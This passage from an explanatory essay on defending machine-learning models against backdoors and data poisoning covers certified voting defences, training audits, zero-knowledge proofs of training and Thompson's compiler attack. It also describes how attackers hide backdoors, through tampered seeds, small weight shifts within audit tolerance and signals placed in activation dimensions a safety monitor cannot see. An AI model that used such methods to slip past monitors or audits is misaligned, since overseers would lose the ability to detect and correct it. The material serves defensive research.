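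The defender wins by relearning the function it was given. It labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with that function and uses a learning algorithm to predict the output on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and reports a trigger if the majority prediction differs from the given function's output. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so most of the predictions are the same as if the defender had learned from $f$.

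For example, if $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 inputs, and with enough rounds the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. Random testing misses rare triggers, but their rarity helps the defender here, because a function that treats very few inputs differently is unusual and relearning removes the exception.

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time. If the class is efficiently PAC learnable, an efficient learning algorithm can replace it, which makes the defence efficient too. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. Christiano and colleagues give the example of decision trees whose inputs are strings of yes-or-no values, with every string equally likely. The defender only has to follow the input through the tree and raise an alarm if it passes through too many questions.

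Suppose the original tree has 1,000 endpoints. A random input reaches a given endpoint $k$ questions deep with probability $2^{-k}$, so fewer than one input in 2,000 gets past 20 questions. Suppose also that the trigger passes through $a$ questions in the original tree and $b$ in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that shares the trigger's answers to all those questions, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs. If they disagree on at most $2^{-41}$ of inputs, or about one in two trillion, then $a+b$ is at least 41. Since $a$ is almost always 20 or less, $b$ is almost always at least 21, and the alarm goes off. The test takes no longer than running the tree once.

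No efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can express about as much as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation, the scrambling method Kalavasis and colleagues used, is possible. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function and scrambles it. To plant the backdoor, he replaces the function's secret key with a "punctured" key, which works everywhere except at $x^*$ and reveals nothing about the correct answer there. He then inserts a wrong answer at $x^*$ and scrambles the result.

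If the attacker had written in the right answer, the two functions would agree on every input, and the scrambling would hide the difference in their code. A defender who could tell the right answer from the wrong one could predict a bit that the punctured key conceals. So no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing, even when given $x^*$ and the whole circuit.

This rules out an efficient defence that works for every network, but a function whose correct outputs look random is nothing like a loan classifier. The positive results have a more serious limitation, because they assume a random trigger. An application that carries Snoogle's signature is not a random draw from ordinary applications, so the theorems don't guarantee that the defender will flag it. Relearning might still work, because a model trained on ordinary applications would never be trained on a valid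 signature. The bank should start this training from its own weights, since a student model built on the same base as its teacher can inherit a backdoor even from teacher outputs unrelated to it.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

If the bank trains its own classifier on the broker's records, it can get a certificate for individual decisions knowing only how much poison there might be. Levine and Feizi (2020) showed how in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The bank splits the records into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every application. Each record's contents determine which part it goes into, so adding or removing one record changes only one part and can affect only one vote.

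Suppose 251 models vote 151 to 100 to refuse a loan. If the broker inserted 25 poisoned records, they can have changed at most 25 votes, and without them the result would still have been at least 126 to 125 for refusal. In general, if the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, no set of up to

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

inserted or removed records can change the result, with a small correction for ties. Altering a record counts as removing one and inserting another, which can affect two parts. The same vote therefore covers only 12 altered records.

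The proof holds only if training is repeatable, so the bank has to sort the records within each part and fix the random numbers in advance. Nobody has to detect the poison, so the impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues doesn't apply.

The method might suit a small loan classifier. If the bank splits a million records among 1,001 models, each model gets about 1,000. A vote of 751 to 250 then proves that the decision would have been the same whichever 250 records were removed, and 250 is the number of poisoned records in the broker's file. However, a genuine pattern that appears in only 200 records can reach at most 200 of the models, and the others may outvote them.

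Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models on about 50 images each from a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The models were right 76.97% of the time on average, but their vote was right on 95.85% of test images. For half of the test images, the vote was provably right despite up to 448 inserted or removed training images. Colour photographs from CIFAR-10 were much harder. With 50 models, the vote was right 70.16% of the time, and for half of the images it was provably right despite up to nine changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the guarantee fell to five changes, because each model had too few training images.

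The certificates are much larger if the broker can change labels but not records, because all the models can then share what they learn from the unlabelled data and only the labels need to be split among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.02%, and half of the images were certified against 392 changed labels.

Voting also protects against triggers in the applications themselves. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the condition that the trigger must not work on models trained without the poison. The certificate proves only that the poison didn't change the answer. If ordinary training produces film-review models that react to "tomatoes", they may vote for the wrong answer by a wide margin, and the certificate will still be valid.

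### The cost for a language model

The main obstacle for large language models is the number of separate models required. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens, and 250 documents were enough to poison it. Certifying against that many documents requires a lead of about 500 votes, and therefore about 500 models even if they all agree. Splitting the training text among them would leave each with about 520 million tokens. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size.

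Training all 500 of these small models would take about one five-hundredth of the computation needed for the large one, but none of them would be nearly as capable. The bank could instead keep all 500 models at 13 billion parameters and use roughly the same total computation as training one, since each token would still go through only one model. But each model would have seen far too little text for its size, and every answer would take 500 times as much computation as with a single model.

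Free text is also hard to vote on, because 500 models will rarely write the same sentence. They could vote on one token at a time, but the certificate for the whole answer would be only as strong as the one for the token with the narrowest vote. Splitting only the fine-tuning data would take less compute, because the models could share a base model and train only a small add-on for each part. The certificate would cover poison in the fine-tuning data but not a backdoor in the base model.

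Reusing records can reduce the loss of quality. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses a fixed scheme to put each record into the training sets of several models, which gives every model more data and yields stronger certificates. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture* may limit such improvements. It holds that if a task takes $n$ clean examples to learn, a training set of $N$ examples can withstand at most on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting already comes within a constant factor of this limit if the models learn from as few examples as possible. For 260 million documents and 250 poisoned ones, the conjecture implies, ignoring constants, that a good certified language model would have to be learnable from about a million documents. If the conjecture is true, splitting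 the data differently can't remove that requirement, so large improvements would have to come from models that need much less text.

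## Can an auditor certify the training process instead of the model?

Splitting the data and taking a vote works for a bank that trains its own classifier. A bank that buys Snoogle's classifier can instead ask an auditor to verify how Snoogle made it. The auditor then doesn't have to analyse the finished weights, where a backdoor may be undetectable. But the auditor has to check every step from the loan records to the classifier that the bank runs, because Snoogle could plant a backdoor at any step that nobody checks.

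| Link | What an auditor can establish | What the bank still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Who signed the records | That the signer's records are honest |
| Commitment to the data | That nobody has changed the records since a certain date | The hash function |
| Training code | Which program Snoogle declared | That reviewers would notice a backdoor in it |
| Random numbers | That Snoogle could not choose them | That at least one party to the coin toss was honest |
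| Computation | That this code, data and randomness produce these weights | The auditor, a chip maker or a cryptographic assumption |
| Deployed weights | That the bank has the file the auditor checked | The computer that runs it |

### Fixing the data in advance

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. If Snoogle publishes the hash of its dataset before training, it can't later claim to have used a different one. The published hash is called a commitment. If Snoogle adds random characters to the file before hashing it, the hash reveals nothing about the records.

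A Merkle tree lets the auditor check single records against a commitment. Snoogle hashes every record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. To prove that a record is among the million it committed to, Snoogle supplies the record and the 20 other hashes (640 bytes) needed to recompute the root from it.

A commitment doesn't show where the records came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes committing to the sources, licences and preprocessing steps along with the data. A credit bureau could also sign the records it supplies. But a signature only proves who vouched for a record, so the broker's signature would be valid even if he signed 250 poisoned records.

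Snoogle can commit to its training code in the same way. People then have to read the code to make sure it doesn't, for example, build a signature checker into the classifier.

### Rerunning parts of the training

An auditor could check the computation by repeating it, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, calls a full rerun unworkable, partly because developers won't want to reveal their data and weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) estimates that a government auditing every model this way would need as much computing as all AI developers combined.

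They propose a protocol called proof-of-training-data, which needs less computation. Snoogle saves the weights at regular intervals during training and gives the auditor these checkpoints, along with the data, code and random seeds. The auditor picks two consecutive checkpoints and reruns only the training between them, starting from the earlier one.

Rounding prevents an exact match, as it does when a language model is rerun. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics chip adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. The tiny differences grow over thousands of training steps.

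The auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the two reported checkpoints and $\hat W_i$ the weights at the end of the rerun. Choi and colleagues divide the mismatch by the average distance that the weights moved:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\|\hat W_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac12\left(\|\hat W_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}.$$

The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below some limit. With a limit of 0.01, Snoogle could secretly shift the weights by about 1% of the distance they moved, in any direction. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't detect small changes to the weights, and that an attacker could use them to insert a backdoor.

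*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded in close cases, so that an auditor with a different chip can round the same way. Their results should then be identical. The method still requires a third party whom Snoogle trusts with its data and the bank trusts to report honestly.

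### How many segments to check

Suppose the training has 1,000 segments. If Snoogle cheated in 100 of them, an auditor who reran 29 at random would have a 95% chance of catching it. If Snoogle cheated in only one, the auditor would have to rerun 950 for the same chance. A backdoor may need only one segment, since 250 poisoned documents would easily fit in it. The auditor should rerun the last few segments, because no later training would weaken a backdoor planted there.

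Snoogle also mustn't know in advance which segments the auditor will check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer commits to its checkpoints after each pass through the data. The verifier then selects segments to check using a random number generated after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test that covers every segment. They found that language models briefly fit the text they have just trained on better than other text. For a training example $d$ and weights $W$, they measure this as

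$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on withheld examples} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where the loss is the model's prediction error. On average, $M$ peaks at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that contained $d$. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for its own segment's data, Snoogle probably didn't train on those data. Testing 1% of the examples brings the cost of the new checks to about 1.3% of the computation for training.

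In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this test exposed a trainer who spliced two training runs together and one who faked checkpoints by averaging real ones. It can't expose secret additions to the data, because the auditor doesn't know which extra examples to test, but large additions show up as unusually big changes in the weights, and rerunning the segment can confirm them. Choi and colleagues say the method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data aren't known in advance.

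### Tossing a coin with Snoogle

Rerunning a segment of training will produce a match even if Snoogle hid a backdoor in its random numbers, and some undetectable backdoors require only tampered random numbers. The rerun will also match if Snoogle tampered with the order of the training records. Choi and colleagues cite attacks that manipulate the weights by rearranging ordinary records.

Choi and colleagues therefore derive the random seed from the hashes of all the training examples and a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Changing any example changes the seed completely, so the trainer can't tailor the data to a known order. But the 32-bit number lets Snoogle choose among more than four billion seeds, and each harmless edit to a record gives it another four billion. Training a model for every seed would take too much computation, but Snoogle could quickly check the starting weights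 each one produces.

A joint coin toss takes away this choice. Manuel Blum published the idea in the early 1980s, for two people who want to toss a coin over the telephone but don't trust each other. Snoogle and the bank could use it as follows:

1. Snoogle commits to its data and code.
2. Snoogle picks a 256-bit string $a$ and sends the bank a commitment to it.
3. The bank picks a 256-bit string $b$ and sends it to Snoogle.
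4. Snoogle reveals $a$, and both sides compute the seed $s = a \oplus b$, which has a 1 wherever $a$ and $b$ differ.

For any fixed $a$, each possible $b$ gives a different seed. So if the bank picks $b$ at random, every seed is equally likely, whatever Snoogle chose. Without the commitment in step 2, Snoogle could wait for $b$ and then claim to have picked whichever $a$ gives the seed it wants.

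Snoogle still learns the seed before the bank does, so if it doesn't like the result, it can pretend the connection failed and ask to start again. The bank should treat a refusal to reveal $a$ as a failed audit. It should also ask how many training runs Snoogle started, because a supplier that is allowed to discard models can repeat the whole procedure until it gets one with a natural weakness it can exploit.

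### Proving the training without revealing it

If Snoogle won't show its data and weights to anyone, it could offer a zero-knowledge proof that running a given algorithm on the committed dataset produces the committed weights. Such a proof establishes that the statement is true and reveals nothing else.

The proof has to be much easier to check than the training was to carry out. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, shows how this is possible. Suppose Snoogle claims that $AB = C$, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recomputing the product the usual way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the auditor picks a list $r$ of 1,000 random numbers and checks whether

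$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

which takes three million. If $C$ is wrong, then $AB - C$ has a row that isn't all zeros, and a random $r$ will almost never hide it. In arithmetic modulo a prime near $2^{254}$, the chance is about $2^{-254}$.

Zero-knowledge systems use a more elaborate version of this check that works on committed numbers without revealing them. For steps other than sums and products, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. All the arithmetic uses whole numbers, so the order of addition no longer matters, but the proof covers a version of the training with coarser rounding than usual.

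Proving that training was done correctly still takes a lot of computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves training by gradient descent. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each training iteration of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, although checking the proof takes 0.13 seconds. The rerun method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training* is about 220 times more efficient per iteration than Kaizen on a similar network. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update for a different network with 10 million parameters, so proving time depends heavily on the network and the proof system.

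The largest model with a proved training step appears to have 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches this size by freezing the model and training only small LoRA add-ons in one part of each layer. For the slower of its two 13-billion-parameter models, proving one step on a single example took one graphics chip 249 seconds, plus 554 seconds for the commitments. Checking the proof took under four seconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 93 days. An ordinary step of this kind probably takes the same chip less than a second, so proving a step takes at least several hundred times as long as running it.

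Even then, the proof covers only the add-ons, so it would be valid even if the frozen model contained a backdoor. Proving the pretraining of such a model is far out of reach with these methods, because the work grows with the number of iterations, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out. They also describe earlier proofs as starting from the training data and a random seed. Such a proof can't replace the coin toss if Snoogle picks the seed.

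Liang and colleagues' own system looks much faster, at 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion parameters, but it proves how accurate the finished model is rather than how it was trained. (The 131 seconds is a sum of benchmarks for separate operations, not the time for a complete proof.) Snoogle commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and Snoogle proves how well the model predicts them. Committing first prevents Snoogle from tuning the model to the test or swapping in another model, but a backdoored model can still pass the test. Liang and colleagues caution against reading their certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

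### Trusting the chip maker

Hardware attestation checks the computation with much less overhead. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, which runs a program out of reach of the computer's owner. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If Snoogle trains the model inside such an environment, the bank can check the signature to learn which program ran, without seeing Snoogle's data.

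Akgül and colleagues point out that these environments can't establish on their own which data a trainer used. The attested program would also have to hash the records it reads, so the auditor can compare the hash with Snoogle's commitment. The signature doesn't show that the program is free of mistakes or that its random numbers are fair.

The bank also has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key, because anyone with the key can sign a report about training that never took place. If Snoogle owns the computer, it can open the case. In the WireTap attack of 2025, researchers recovered such a key from an Intel processor by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory.

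### A certificate for an add-on

*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) certifies a finished LoRA add-on to a public model rather than the process that trained it. It assumes that whoever runs the model has a safety monitor that reads the model's activations through a known matrix $M$. The monitor can't detect any change $\delta$ to the activations for which $M\delta = 0$. With the monitor studied on GPT-2, these changes span 640 of the 768 dimensions, and a backdoor could respond to a signal there.

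Looking for suspicious use of the invisible dimensions doesn't work. An honestly trained add-on had 88% of its weight there (measured by the size of the matrix), and a random one had 91%. Dahlem and Vieira instead have the publisher build the add-on so that it can't read those dimensions at all. A LoRA add-on is a product $BA$, in which $A$ selects what to read from the activations and $B$ determines what to write. If $A = CM$ for some matrix $C$, then for every invisible change

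$$BA\,\delta = BCM\delta = 0.$$

The publisher proves in zero knowledge that $A - CM = 0$, without revealing $A$ or $C$. The verifier tests this with ten random lists of numbers, as for a matrix product. A false claim passes with probability about $2^{-130}$. For all 12 layers of GPT-2, the proof took 555 seconds to produce and 4.1 seconds to check. In a separate test on a model with half a billion parameters, add-ons that could read only a quarter of the dimensions kept 98–99% of the benefit of ordinary add-ons.

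This certificate rules out one kind of backdoor, relative to one monitor, in one part of the add-on. It doesn't cover triggers that are visible to the monitor, or the public base model, which can still read the invisible dimensions. Dahlem and Vieira built an add-on that passes every check and changes the model's output seven times as much on a trigger prompt as on other prompts. The bank would need the monitor to recognise that trigger.

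ServeGuard also checks that the add-on the bank loads matches the publisher's commitment. For a complete model, the bank can compare hashes. Any later conversion, such as compressing the weights to save memory, produces a different file, so the bank should do the conversion itself or have the auditor check it. Dahlem and Vieira note that their check doesn't prove that the computer then uses the weights the bank loaded. If Snoogle runs the model on its own servers, the bank would need attestation or a separate proof for each answer.

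### The compiler that hid its own backdoor

Ken Thompson described a similar problem in software in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, the instructions that a computer runs. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret password. He then added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. He could then remove every trace from the source, and anyone who compiled the clean source with his binary would still get a compromised compiler.

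David A. Wheeler published his answer, diverse double-compiling, in 2005. Let $S$ be the compiler's source code, $A$ the suspect binary, and $T$ a compiler of independent origin.

1. Compile $S$ with $T$ to get a binary $X$. Its instructions will differ from those of $A$, but both programs should do what $S$ specifies.
2. Compile $S$ again, this time with $X$, to get a binary $Y$.

If $A$ was made by compiling $S$ with itself, with nothing added, then $Y$ and $A$ should be identical, because programs that do the same thing compiled both from the same source. If $A$ contains Thompson's additions, $Y$ will lack them and the files will differ, unless $T$ contains the same additions.

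In machine learning, the data and training code correspond to the source code, the weights to the binary, and the training software and chips to the compiler. Wheeler's method requires that compiling the same source twice gives the same result. Repeating a training run normally gives different weights, but controlled rounding can make them identical.

Independence is harder to achieve. Two correct compilers produce programs that behave the same way, because the definition of the programming language determines what each program should do. Two independent training libraries may produce classifiers that disagree about some applicants, and nothing defines which is right. The libraries have to produce the same weights only if someone specifies every rounding step. Under such a specification, repeating the training with another maker's chips and software could expose a compromised chip or library.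 Double compilation has no counterpart in this setting, because a loan classifier can't train another classifier.

Wheeler's method shows that a binary matches its source, but people must still judge whether the source contains a backdoor. Programmers can do this by reading the source, because it describes what the program does and a secret password would look wrong. But a poisoned loan record may look like any other. A model learned to answer in French from lists of numbers that contained no French, much as Thompson's clean source contained no trace of his password. If another model wrote some of the training data, the auditor may have to verify that model's training too, and so on back to the first model.

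### A faithful record of poisoned data

Suppose Snoogle committed to the data, reviewers read the code, the bank helped choose the seed, and a proof covers every training step. Snoogle can then no longer hide a backdoor by tampering with the weights or the random numbers, which rules out the kinds that are hardest to detect. It could still poison the records, as the broker does.

A proof that Snoogle trained the model on dataset $D$ guarantees only that the training used every record in the committed file, including any poisoned ones. The auditor still has to check whether $D$ is clean.

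The bank could ask Snoogle to use a procedure that tolerates some poison, such as the vote among separately trained models. If Snoogle proved that it had followed the procedure, the bank would have the same certificate for each decision as if it had trained the models itself. But that certificate depends on a limit on the number of poisoned records, and the bank has no basis for setting that limit if Snoogle supplied the records.
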